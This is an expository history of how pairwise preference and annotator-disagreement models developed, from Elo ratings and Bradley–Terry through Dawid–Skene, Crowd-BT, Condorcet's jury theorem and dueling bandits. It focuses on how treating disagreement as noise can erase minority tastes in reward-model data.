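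Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, made ratings of this kind a routine part of chess. He became chairman of the United States Chess Federation's rating committee in 1959. The federation adopted his system in 1960, and the World Chess Federation followed in 1970. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, treats rating as a measurement problem. A player's performance varies, and one tournament is not always a reliable guide to strength, so the rating combines many performances.

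In the logistic version of his system, the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is A's rating minus B's. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76. The stronger player should therefore score about 76%, counting draws as half. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units: 200 Elo points equal a score gap of 1.15. Elo originally used a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 200 points for each player's performance. That version also gives 76% for a 200-point gap.

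After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, E is the player's expected score, and K determines how quickly ratings change. Suppose A has 1600 points, B has 1400 and K is 32, so A's expected score is 0.76. If A wins, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.76), or about 7.7 points, and B loses the same number. If B wins, B gains 24.3 points and A loses 24.3. If they draw, A loses 8.3 points and B gains 8.3.

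If A's long-run score is 76%, these gains and losses balance and the gap stays near 200 on average. If A scores more than that, the gap grows until the prediction matches. Reward model training uses the same correction. After each label, it pushes the scores of the chosen and rejected replies apart in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model had given to the choice. The 2017 paper on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences compared its method with Elo's.

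Microsoft's TrueSkill (2006), which Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel developed for online games, separates two kinds of uncertainty that a single Elo rating does not distinguish. It gives each player a skill estimate with a margin of uncertainty, and assumes a fixed amount of variation in performance from game to game. With its usual settings, an estimated lead of 5 points gives about a 65% chance of winning if both players are new, because the estimate may be wrong. If the margin is about one point for each player, the same lead gives about 80%. More games reduce the uncertainty about skill, but not the variation in performance.

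Treating the variation as noise is sound in all these systems. Both players are trying to win the same game, and the rules determine who did, whatever anyone thinks of the players. If A beats B in 76 games out of 100, the other 24 don't represent people who wanted B to be champion. A single rating per player can still misdescribe chess, for example if three players' styles mean that A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Further games would then show that the forecasts were inaccurate, but the error would raise no question of fairness between voters.

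### When the games are opinions

Elo opens his book by calling the opinion poll the most common rating system, and he mentions commercial products among the things a poll can rate. The arithmetic of Elo ratings works equally well if the "players" are two chatbot replies and a "game" is one person's choice between them.

The result then depends on a third party, the person who chooses. Suppose 70% of voters always prefer reply A and 30% always prefer reply B. With many votes and a small K, A's Elo rating will settle around 147 points above B's. If a new group of voters is evenly split, the ratings will become equal, although neither reply has changed. A chess player's rating depends on the pool of opponents, but not on the spectators' preferences.

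The 30% of votes for reply B differ from upsets in chess, where B can win some games even though A is the stronger player, because strength means how often a player wins. To conclude that reply A is better because it wins 70% of votes, a researcher must also assume either that the majority's opinion determines which reply is better, or that the voters are all trying to detect some quality and most of them succeed.

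The second assumption is sometimes reasonable. If researchers ask annotators which of two summaries contains a false statement, the votes resemble a triangle test, and more votes should help find the answer. If they ask which summary the annotators like, the votes resemble those of Bradley's consumer panel. Researchers can tell which case applies only from the task and the instructions.

### One chooser and many

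R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived the formula from a principle about a single person's choices. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), he assumed that a person chooses each option with some probability. His choice axiom states that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive weight and that the person chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If A, B and C have weights of 6, 3 and 1, the person chooses A over B two times in three when only those two are available. When all three are available, the probability of choosing A falls to 60% and that of choosing B to 30%, so the odds are still two to one.

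With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The randomness is in one individual's choices, as in Thurstone's original theory, and Luce's axiom does not explain what causes it. Even if every member of a group obeys the axiom, the group's combined choices may not.

Suppose equal numbers of drivers and bus lovers can travel by car or by red bus. Drivers give the car a weight of 9 and any bus a weight of 1, while bus lovers do the reverse. Half of all trips are by car. The operator then adds a blue bus, which everyone considers exactly as good as the red one.

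| Share of trips by car | Drivers | Bus lovers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or red bus | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Car, red bus or blue bus | 82% | 5% | 44% |

Applying Luce's axiom to the travellers as a whole would give the car, the red bus and the blue bus equal weight, so the predicted share of trips by car would be only 33%. That is too low because most of the blue bus's passengers had switched from the red one.

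The 44% does not prove that travellers are of different types. One person whose mood varies between wanting to drive and wanting to ride might also treat the buses as duplicates, and then the blue bus would take riders only from the red one. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review, with the example of one listener choosing between a Debussy recording and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony.

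### Economists and the random term

The economist Daniel McFadden gave the formula another interpretation in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1974). He started from a random utility model, in which each option's value is the sum of a fixed part and a random part, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the random parts are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve. This gives the Bradley–Terry formula, with the fixed parts as the scores.

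McFadden used the fixed part to describe the representative tastes of a population, and the random part to describe how an individual's tastes differed from them. More generally, economists used the random part for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the researcher's data. A traveller may take the bus because she likes to read on the way, and her choice will look random only to a researcher who doesn't know that.

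On this interpretation, the formula applies well to the 100 annotators with fixed and opposite preferences. A probability of 70% means that 70 of them choose A. Transport planners and manufacturers want this number because they usually need to forecast how many people will choose each option. Researchers can also add a person's measured characteristics, such as income, to the fixed part of the model, so that it predicts some of the differences between people instead of leaving them in the random term.

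McFadden's basic model nevertheless has a weakness when the same people choose repeatedly. It draws a new random term for every choice, so it treats a lasting taste as if it might disappear by the next day. Economists developed mixed logit to deal with this and with the bus problem. Instead of one set of preferences with random variation around it, the model has a distribution of preferences across people. Each person follows the logistic formula with their own score gap, and the probability for the population is the average:

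P(A over B) = average over people of 1 / (1 + e^(−dᵢ)),

where dᵢ is person i's gap between A and B. For the car and the red bus, the gap is +2.2 for drivers and −2.2 for bus lovers, and the average probability is 50%, although no traveller's own gap is zero. McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can come as close as one likes to the choice probabilities of any random utility model.

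Choice data are more informative when they record which choices came from the same person, as with annotators who answer the same question twice. Two different travellers, drawn at random, will both choose the car over the red bus 25% of the time, but one traveller who chooses twice will take the car both times 41% of the time. If each person makes only one anonymous choice between the same two options, any distribution of preferences that averages to the observed percentage will fit equally well.

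By 2000, economists had a standard method, mixed logit, for fitting the logistic formula to people whose preferences differ, and a theorem showing how flexible the method was. Mixed logit does not determine how to aggregate those preferences. For example, it can estimate that half the travellers strongly prefer the bus, but a city with room for either a bus lane or another car lane must still decide whose preferences to follow.

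## Combining labels from many annotators, 1979–2016

By 2000, economists could model people who want different things. Researchers who collected labels for machine learning instead used a model that statisticians had devised for medical records, in which people differ only in how often they get the answer wrong. This model works well when a question has a correct answer, but on a question of taste it can rate a careful annotator as unreliable because her taste is in the minority.

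### Doctors who disagree about a patient

Two clinicians may ask a patient the same question and record different answers, and often nobody can check who was right. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates without knowing the patient's "true" response (their quotation marks). In their example, five anaesthetists read forms describing 45 patients and graded each patient's fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. One of them graded all the forms three times.

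The model assumes that each patient has one true grade, which nobody observes. Each anaesthetist has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each answer for each true grade. A cautious anaesthetist might put 70% of the fittest patients in the top grade and 30% in the grade below. With four grades, the table has 16 entries, 12 of them free, because each row must add up to 100%. The model also assumes that the answers are independent once the true grade is fixed. The manual for Stan, a statistical programming language, calls this a noisy-measurement model and notes that the "raters" can equally be diagnostic tests.

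The researcher knows neither the true grades nor the error tables, but she can estimate each from the other. She starts with a guess at the grades, such as the majority answer for each patient, and fills in the tables by counting. She then uses the tables to calculate the probability of each grade for each patient, re-estimates the tables from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. This procedure is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene described as slow but sure. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a tool that combines crowdworkers' labels, sets out the same two steps.

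### Outvoting the majority

Suppose an item's true label is equally likely to be 1 or 0. Annotator A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. A answers 1, while B and C answer 0.

- If the truth is 1, these answers have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If the truth is 0, they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The odds are four to one, so the label is 1 with probability 0.8, and A's single vote outweighs the other two. This is a weighted vote in which each annotator's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of her accuracy to her error rate. A's weight is 2.20, and the other two annotators each have a weight of 0.41.

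Learning the accuracies without an answer key is harder. Suppose the three annotators label 1,000 items, half of them truly 1, and their answers follow exactly the average pattern these accuracies produce. All three agree on 340 items. A disagrees with the other two on 180, B on 240 and C on 240. If the researcher starts by trusting the majority, A looks 82% accurate and the others 76%. On those figures, A has only a 31% chance of being right when the other two outvote her. The next round of estimates raises this to 41%. It passes 50% on the sixth round, but getting close to 80% takes hundreds more.

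The method can find the better annotator because A agrees with B on 58% of the items and with C on 58%, while B and C agree with each other on only 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. If each annotator has a single error rate, the only accuracies above 50% that reproduce all three figures are 90% for A and 60% for B and C. Accuracies of 10% for A and 40% for B and C, with every true label reversed, fit just as well. To rule them out, the researcher has to assume that annotators are usually right or obtain some true labels from elsewhere.

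An annotator's estimated accuracy depends on whom she agrees with. This is a reasonable way to find the most accurate of three doctors if they make their mistakes independently.

### A careful minority

Suppose ten equally careful annotators compare many pairs of chatbot replies. Each picks the reply she actually prefers nine times out of ten. Seven of them share one taste and three share another. The two groups prefer the same reply in five of every eight pairs and different replies in the other three.

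With these labels, the method will treat the preferences of the seven in the majority as the truth and estimate their accuracy at 0.9. Each of the three in the minority will match that "truth" with probability 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.1, which is 0.6. These are the accuracies in the worked example, so if one majority member labels a pair 1 and two minority members label it 0, the method will again put the probability of 1 at 0.8. It will give each minority member less than a fifth of the weight of a majority member, although the minority members are no more careless.

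The weighted vote favours the majority more strongly than a method that ignores who gave each label. On a pair where the annotators' tastes conflict, about 66% of the raw labels favour the majority's reply, and a plain Bradley–Terry model fitted to that pair would preserve this split in the gap between the two replies' scores. If all ten annotators choose the reply they really prefer, the weighted vote gives odds of more than a million to one in favour of the majority's reply.

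A researcher who kept the annotators' names could notice the problem. If the three made independent mistakes 40% of the time, any two of them would agree on 52% of pairs. They would instead agree on 82%, because they depart from the majority on the same pairs and in the same direction. If asked the same question twice, each would also give the same answer 82% of the time. The anaesthetist's three readings of the forms allow a similar check. The model treats them as independent given the true grade, but if she had a settled, unusual opinion of a patient, she would repeat the same "error" each time.

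### Cheap labels and expert labels

*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* mentions later uses of the Dawid–Skene model in bioinformatics and in classifying astronomical images. Language researchers had reason to want the model once they could hire crowdworkers. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anonymous workers do small tasks for small payments. They collected ten labels per item on five language tasks and compared them with experts' labels. They paid two dollars for 7,000 ratings of the emotions in newspaper headlines.

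On some of the tasks, treating disagreement as error was plainly right. In one, workers decided whether "president" in a passage meant the head of a company, the head of another country or the President of the United States. Across 177 passages, their majority answer differed from the official label only once. That passage was about the Egyptian president, but the official label was "head of a company", which nine of the ten workers had rejected.

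The headlines are a less clear case. Six experts and ten workers rated each one from 0 to 100 for anger, fear, joy and other emotions. Snow and colleagues measured how many workers' ratings they had to average to match the experts as well as another expert did. They needed four workers over all the ratings, but two each for anger, disgust and sadness, seven for joy and nine for surprise. Even ten weren't enough for fear.

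The experts did not agree closely with one another. On average, an expert's anger ratings correlated at 0.46 with the mean of the other five experts' ratings, and the figure for surprise was about the same. The average of ten workers' ratings reached 0.68 for anger, so averaging recovered the experts' consensus better than a typical expert did. The experts could disagree without misreading the headlines. A report of a nuclear test may anger one reader and frighten another, and the mean of their ratings may not describe either reader's response.

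Snow and colleagues credited Dawid and Skene as the first to handle several annotators with unknown true labels, but set their own weights more simply, by estimating each worker's error rates from items that experts had already labelled. Weighting the votes raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points on judging which of two events came first. A worker who guessed at random got no weight, and one who was usually wrong got a negative weight, so their vote for one answer counted towards the other.

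They also found that a system trained on one set of workers' labels often beat a system trained on one expert's labels. They suggested that individuals, including experts, tend to have a strong bias, which a mixture of workers dilutes. So they had noticed that people can differ in lasting ways, but they treated the differences as something to cancel out.

In 2010 Vikas Raykar and colleagues extended the Dawid–Skene model with a classifier that uses features of each item, according to Chen, Bennett and colleagues' *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013). Their method could learn to predict the hidden labels while estimating how reliable each annotator was. It gave each annotator two error rates, one for missing cases that are present and one for reporting cases that are absent. Their leading examples were medical, such as radiologists judging whether a lesion is malignant,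 a question a biopsy could settle even if nobody performs one.

### Adding reliability to the Bradley–Terry model

Chen and colleagues brought annotator reliability to pairwise comparisons. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator a number η, the probability that she agrees with the true preference on a pair. If the Bradley–Terry model gives A a probability P of beating B, then

P(annotator picks A) = η × P + (1 − η) × (1 − P).

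If item A scores 2 points higher than item B, P is 88%. An annotator with η = 1 then picks A 88% of the time, and one with η = 0.8 picks A 73% of the time. An annotator with η = 0.5 picks A half the time whatever the scores are, so her labels don't affect the fitted scores. One with η = 0 picks A only 12% of the time, and the fit counts each of her choices as a vote for the other item. Chen and colleagues called annotators with η near 0.5 spammers, and described those with η near 0 as malicious or poorly informed. They considered it an advantage that the model automatically corrects the labels of annotators with η near 0.

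The researchers tested Crowd-BT on reading difficulty, using 491 documents with official levels from 1 to 12. In total, 624 annotators made 12,728 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. With each method at its best setting, the plain Bradley–Terry model put 68.2% of document pairs with different levels in the right order. Taking a majority vote on each pair first gave 67.0%, and Crowd-BT gave 69.8%. The gain was small, perhaps because most of these annotators were good, and about half were perfect by the model's estimate.

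In simulations, Crowd-BT relied heavily on most annotators being right. When their average reliability was only one third and the method started by trusting everyone, it settled on the reversed ranking and ordered 11% of pairs correctly. Checking the annotators first against five pairs with known answers raised the figure to 90%.

Questions of taste have no known answers to check annotators against. Chen and colleagues suggested that a researcher without an expert could use pairs on which at least 90% of more than ten annotators agree. Such a consensus is good evidence about reading difficulty, but on taste it only identifies the majority view, and the model can then badly misrepresent the minority. In the earlier example of 70 annotators who always choose A and 30 who always choose B, the plain model gives a score gap of 0.85. If the 30 also consistently oppose the majority on other pairs,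 Crowd-BT will set their η near 0 and reverse their labels. All 100 annotators' labels then count as evidence for A, and only a penalty on extreme scores keeps the gap finite.

Chen and colleagues suggested, but did not test, using comparisons to rank products for recommender systems, where the data are users' own preferences. The formula does not distinguish a shopper with unusual tastes from a worker who has misunderstood the instructions. The 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used a simpler correction, a single fixed rate of random answers for all annotators.

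### Agreement as a pass mark

Before combining labels, a project had to decide whether they were good enough to use. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because even people who answer at random will sometimes agree. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, kappa, that subtracts the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators check comments for abuse, and each approves 90% of them. If they answered independently, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the comments. If they agree on 88%, κ is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If each had approved half the comments, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 88% agreement would give a κ of 0.76.

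In 1996, Jean Carletta urged researchers on discourse and dialogue to report kappa instead of the various percentages they had been using. She passed on a convention from content analysis, in which a value above 0.8 counts as good reliability and one between 0.67 and 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. This approach suited her problem because a researcher who invents a scheme for classifying remarks in a conversation needs to know whether other people can apply it consistently. If they can't, the categories may reflect only the inventor's own judgment.

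When the threshold is used as a general pass mark, a project that falls short has reason to rewrite the instructions, retrain the annotators or drop the hard items. Each of these changes can remove real confusion, but it can also push annotators towards one answer before the final labels exist, so that later users of the data see less disagreement than there was.

Kappa also doesn't distinguish random error from settled disagreement. If the 70–30 example is extended to many pairs, with the more popular reply equally likely to appear on the left or the right, two annotators drawn at random agree 58% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the average κ is 0.16. The average is the same whether everyone wavers in the same way or the annotators form two firm camps. With camps, κ is 1 for two people from the same camp and −1 for two from opposite camps, but a single published average hides both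 values. Settled disagreement can also lower reliability among experts. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) concluded this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* after interviewing three psychiatrists whose agreement in scoring chatbot replies fell well below the usual minimum.

### Condorcet's jury

Condorcet, one of the founders of social choice theory, had already treated disagreement among voters as error in 1785. He assumed that one of two options really is better for society and that each voter, judging independently, is more likely than not to identify it. By his jury theorem, the option with more votes is then more likely to be the right one, and the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

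Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives the example of 100 voters who are each right 60% of the time and who split 55 to 45. That split is about 58 times more probable if the majority is right than if it is wrong. A small margin among mediocre judges is therefore strong evidence, provided they judge independently and the question has a correct answer.

Young contrasts this "rationalist" view with the "relativist" view that dominated 20th-century social choice theory, which holds that people disagree because their values differ and that a vote should find a fair compromise. He thinks the rationalist view fits more cases than its critics allow. For example, members of a central bank's committee may all want the same level of inflation and disagree only about which interest rate will produce it. If two members of a committee have been right 90% of the time and the other three 60% of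 the time, Young recommends giving each of the first two votes about 5.4 times as much weight as each of the others. These are the weights from the worked example, and the formula is the one Snow and colleagues describe for weighting crowdworkers by accuracy.

Condorcet's approach gives an answer even when majorities form a cycle. In one of his examples, 60 voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. Young supposes that the options are three policies for reducing crime, so that a true ranking exists, and that every voter has the same chance p > ½ of judging any pair correctly. The most probable ranking is the one that agrees with the most individual judgments. This is b, c, a, which agrees with 27 + 42 + 35 = 104 of them. The next best, a, b, c, agrees with 33 + 42 + 25 = 100. If p is 0.6, b, c, a is about five times as probable as a, b, c. Young's earlier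 paper, *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), notes that the Borda count, which ranks options by their total wins over all voters and opponents, sometimes gives a better estimate of the single best option.

The same ranking can also be justified without assuming that there is a truth to find. It is the median of the voters' opinions, meaning that it contradicts as few of their pairwise preferences as possible. Young concludes that the two views are compatible under suitable conditions and can lead to the same rule.

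Someone estimating a fact should give more weight to the people who have usually been right, but this is no reason to give one person 5.4 votes and another one vote when the goal is a fair compromise. If "usually right" means "usually with the majority", the weights make the compromise less fair.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, asked which familiar voting rules are the best way to recover a correct outcome from noisy votes. Only some are, if the votes must be independent given the correct outcome. Without that condition every voting rule qualifies, because some pattern of errors can always be constructed to suit it. Treating votes as noisy therefore narrows the choice of rule only if they are independent, an assumption that the three annotators with a shared taste violate.

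### Dissent among the people who collected labels

By 2013 some annotation researchers were arguing that looking for a single true label discarded information. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who worked on extracting facts from medical texts, asked crowdworkers which relations a sentence expressed between two terms, such as a drug and a disease. They kept the full distribution of answers for each sentence instead of choosing a single answer. Jafari and colleagues summarise the resulting framework, CrowdTruth, as the claim that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity, which a single label hides.

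In a 2015 article on what they called the myths of human annotation, Aroyo and Welty compared three sentences that mention antibiotics and typhus. The first states that antibiotics are the standard treatment for typhus. The second only implies that antibiotics treat typhus, by saying that patients who received them had side effects. The third says that antibiotics were scarce in wartime, so people used an insecticide against the insects that spread typhus. The less explicit the sentence, the fewer workers marked it as saying that antibiotics treat typhus. The share of workers who say yes therefore measures how directly each sentence expresses the relation, whereas a forced yes or no would make all three look equally clear.

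Aroyo and Welty still looked for careless workers and didn't claim that every unusual answer is informative. They checked who disagreed with the others across many sentences, including clear ones, which distinguishes a bad worker from a vague sentence. This check is less reliable for a worker who applies a different but defensible standard to every sentence, since she will also disagree with the others repeatedly.

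Barbara Plank, Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard made a similar case about grammar in 2014. Annotators who mark each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on follow detailed guidelines, and projects usually treat the remaining disagreements as mistakes. Plank and her colleagues found that annotators confused the same categories in different kinds of text and, to some extent, in different languages, whereas careless mistakes should be fairly random. Most of the conflicting labels they examined involved cases on which linguists could reasonably differ. For example, the category of "out" in "she went out" depends on one's theory of grammar.

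In a companion paper of the same year, they also used the disagreements to train a program to label words. They first measured which categories annotators tended to confuse in a small sample of tweets that two people had labelled. In training, they then penalized the program less for confusing categories that people often disagreed about, and more for errors that people rarely made. The program did better than one trained with equal penalties, even on text labelled under the same guidelines, which suggests that the disagreements were not pure noise.

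These findings are good evidence that disagreement has structure, even in tasks where a single correct answer is more plausible than it is for chatbot replies. But the structure was mostly in the sentences and categories, so it does not establish lasting differences between people. The researchers also had less need to ask whose answer should prevail, because a program that labels grammar can report that a word is 70% likely to be a preposition, whereas a chatbot has to send one reply.

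## Learning from a single trainer, 2005–2016

While crowdsourcing researchers combined labels from hundreds of strangers, researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning usually relied on one person at a time. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. When nobody could write down a suitable reward, researchers asked a person to judge the program's behaviour, aiming to make it do what that person had in mind. Since only one person was judging, the obvious explanation for conflicting answers was that the person had been inconsistent.

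### Thurstone's equation in machine learning

*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) set out a noise model that later robotics researchers borrowed. Each item x has a hidden score f(x), and items with similar features tend to have similar scores. The method represents this similarity with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, so it can predict preferences about items that nobody has compared.

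The noise term is the one in Thurstone's Case V, although Chu and Ghahramani presented their formula as new and did not cite him. Each score has an independent bell-curve error with standard deviation σ, so

P(v over u) = Φ((f(v) − f(u)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(z) is the area below z on a standard bell curve.

Like the Bradley–Terry model, the formula ignores who made each comparison, so differences in taste would appear as small score gaps or a large σ. This problem did not arise in the tests because they derived comparisons from one existing number per item, which meant the comparisons never contradicted each other. With housing data from Boston, for example, the item with the higher recorded value counted as preferred. After 700 comparisons, the method got about 13% of new pairs wrong, or 10% in a version that learned which features mattered. The tests show that the method can recover a hidden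 ranking, but provide little evidence about how it handles real disagreement.

The mathematics allowed more than one utility function. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the earlier framework to several conflicting utilities.

### Robots and their trainers

Robotics researchers asked experts for judgments because an expert may know how a swarm of robots should behave without knowing what to reward each robot for. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), the robot demonstrates a behaviour, the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far, and the robot updates its estimate of what the expert wants and tries again.

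The estimate is a weighted sum of the features of a demonstration. The method looks for weights that put each preferred demonstration at least 1 point ahead of its rival. Where an answer doesn't fit, it tolerates a shortfall, called slack, and it minimises

½|w|² + C × (total slack),

where w is the list of weights and C sets the price of slack. Suppose the expert prefers A to B one day and B to A the next. Any gap between −1 and 1 then costs the same total slack of 2. The first term favours small weights, so with no other data the gap will be zero and the two answers cancel out.

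Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, kept this arrangement but chose demonstrations more carefully to save the expert's time. They reported that, on two standard test problems, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy (a rule for choosing actions).

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked for less still. Their expert sees two short clips that start from the same situation and picks the one closer to the behaviour they have in mind. Let g be how much closer clip A is than clip B. The expert picks A if g exceeds a random bell-curve error with standard deviation σ, so

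P(A over B) = Φ(g / σ).

Wilson and colleagues took this error term from Chu and Ghahramani and explained that it accounts for mistakes the expert may make when the clips are hard to tell apart.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a system that learns from ratings instead of comparisons. The trainer watches a program play and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learns to predict this feedback for each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction. After each keypress, it moves its prediction part of the way towards the feedback. If the trainer approves of an action half the time and disapproves the other half, the prediction hovers around zero.

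Knox and Stone gave no probability distribution for the trainer's errors of judgment. They did model reaction time, and in one task they spread the credit for a keypress over events from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. They also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so they wanted a learning method that could follow a changing target. They therefore allowed for conflicting feedback that came from changed standards rather than mistakes.

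Nine people trained programs to play Tetris, and nineteen trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. Each person trained their own programs, so one person's feedback could not cancel out another's. Some trainers got better results than others, and Knox and Stone could call this a difference in skill because they had told everyone to aim for the highest score in the game. If the trainers had been free to choose their own goals, a low-scoring program might have been what its trainer wanted.

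### What counts as a mistake

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from what a person does to the reward they seem to be pursuing. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treated this as a problem of discovering preferences. A perfectly rational person would always take the most valuable action, but real people don't, so researchers often assumed a "noisily rational" person instead. The probability of choosing an action a then rises exponentially with its value Q(a):

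P(a) is proportional to e^(βQ(a)).

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used this rule in 2007. Suppose three routes are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a driver. If β is 1, she takes the best route 67% of the time, the second 24% and the worst 9%. If β is 3, she takes the best route 95% of the time, and if β is 0, she chooses uniformly at random. The rule satisfies Luce's choice axiom, and with two options it is the Bradley–Terry model with scores βQ.

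Economists had used the same curve to account for tastes they hadn't measured. In inverse reinforcement learning, β describes how reliably one person pursues her own goal, so choosing a less valuable action counts as a mistake.

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) introduced another error model to represent the user's competence directly, using a threshold δ that is larger for less competent users. If the true gap between two demonstrations exceeds δ, the user always picks the better one. For a smaller gap z, the user picks the better one with probability (δ + z)/(2δ), which falls to 50% when the gap is zero.

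The table gives the probability of picking the better option under each model, with σ, β and δ all set to 1.

| True gap | Chu and Ghahramani | Wilson and colleagues | Noisily rational | Akrour and colleagues, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 69% | 62% | 75% |
| 1 | 76% | 84% | 73% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 98% | 88% | 100% |

In every column, mistakes become rarer as the gap between options widens. This is a sensible assumption about one person, who is more likely to confuse similar options than very different ones.

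Differences in taste can follow the opposite pattern. Suppose two people train a delivery robot, and one cares about speed while the other cares about caution. Both may hesitate between two clips in which the robot moves at nearly the same speed, but they will firmly disagree if one clip is very fast and the other very slow. Half the labels will then favour each clip, and fitting any of these formulas will give a gap of zero, the same result as for two clips the trainers can't tell apart.

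### Simulated experts

Wilson and colleagues tested their method with a program in place of the human expert. They designed a good policy by hand for each of four tasks, such as balancing a bicycle, and had the program compare clips with what that policy would do. The program chose its answers at random, using the probabilities from their own formula. The learner recovered good behaviour in all four tasks, and in one, 50 well-chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones.

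Using a program as the trainer was practical because each result was an average over at least 20 runs, so the comparison with 500 random questions alone required at least 10,000 answers. Unlike a human trainer, a program also let researchers be certain of the right answer. They had set the target themselves, so any answer that favoured the worse clip was by definition an error.

In their 2014 paper, Akrour and colleagues gave a simulated user a true reward for each of 25 squares on a grid, then varied both how error-prone the user was and how error-prone the learning program assumed the user to be. They could count the user's mistakes only because they knew the true reward. The user made more mistakes when the program underestimated the user's competence, because the program then learned more slowly and kept showing poor demonstrations, which are harder to compare.

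Experiments with one simulated expert are good evidence that a method works when errors follow the assumed formula. They can't show whether people's conflicting answers are errors of that kind, because the experimenter has assumed that they are. To simulate lasting disagreement, the experimenter would need at least two experts with different targets, and would have to decide which target, or what compromise between them, counts as success. Experimenters who used one expert never had to make that decision.

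Akrour and colleagues briefly acknowledged the possibility of several users when they designed Programming by Feedback (PF) in 2014. They let the user's competence vary over time because the user might change his mind, and added that "one PF run might involve several users." They handled this with the same parameter they used for carelessness, so the method would represent two users with firm and opposite preferences as one user who can't tell the options apart. This was a minor simplification for a robot with one owner, but it mattered more in 2017, when researchers collected comparisons from several contractors.

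### When the majority goes round in a circle

Search engines had to learn from many people. A search company can mix the results of two ranking programs, see which program's results a user clicks, and treat the clicks as the outcome of a duel between the two. In machine learning, the dueling bandits problem is the task of finding the best option through such duels.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, dropped the assumption that each option has a score. They worked directly with the probability that each option beats each other option, and assumed nothing about how these probabilities relate to one another. One of their reasons came from social choice theory, which shows that a population's preferences can be circular even if each user's are not.

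Earlier researchers had usually looked for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a direct comparison. None exists when the options beat each other in a circle. Dudík and colleagues proposed choosing an option at random, with probabilities that give at least an even chance of beating any single option. They called this lottery a von Neumann winner, after John von Neumann, whose theorem on two-player games guarantees that one exists. They drew the idea from game theory and presented it as new, but the voting theorist Peter Fishburn had analysed the same lotteries in 1984.

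The three voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by a two-to-one majority. The lottery picks each option with probability 1/3. A randomly chosen voter then compares its pick with A. If the pick is A, they tie, which counts as a 50% chance of winning. If the pick is B, it wins with probability 1/3, and if it is C, with probability 2/3. The average is 50%, and the same is true against B and C.

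The probabilities are unequal if some majorities are larger than others. In Condorcet's example of 60 voters, a beats b by 6 votes, b beats c by 24, and c beats a by 10. The lottery picks a 60% of the time, b 25% and c 15%. Against b, c loses by 24 votes and a wins by only 6, so the lottery must pick a four times as often as c to break even.

Young's calculation from the same votes put b first and a last, but the lottery picks a more often than the other two combined. Young was estimating a true ranking, whereas the lottery is designed to give a choice that no rival can beat on average.

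Dudík and colleagues also preferred the lottery to the Borda count because adding identical copies of an option can change the Borda winner. If a copy of A is added to the three-way cycle, the lottery only splits A's one-third chance between A and the copy.

They tested how often Condorcet winners exist by comparing groups drawn from 136 search-ranking programs. Larger groups had one less often. However, the clicks came from a model of user behavior, so the result is weak evidence about how often real people's preferences form cycles. Most of the lotteries either chose one option every time or divided the probability among three, and none of the more than one million lotteries used more than five.

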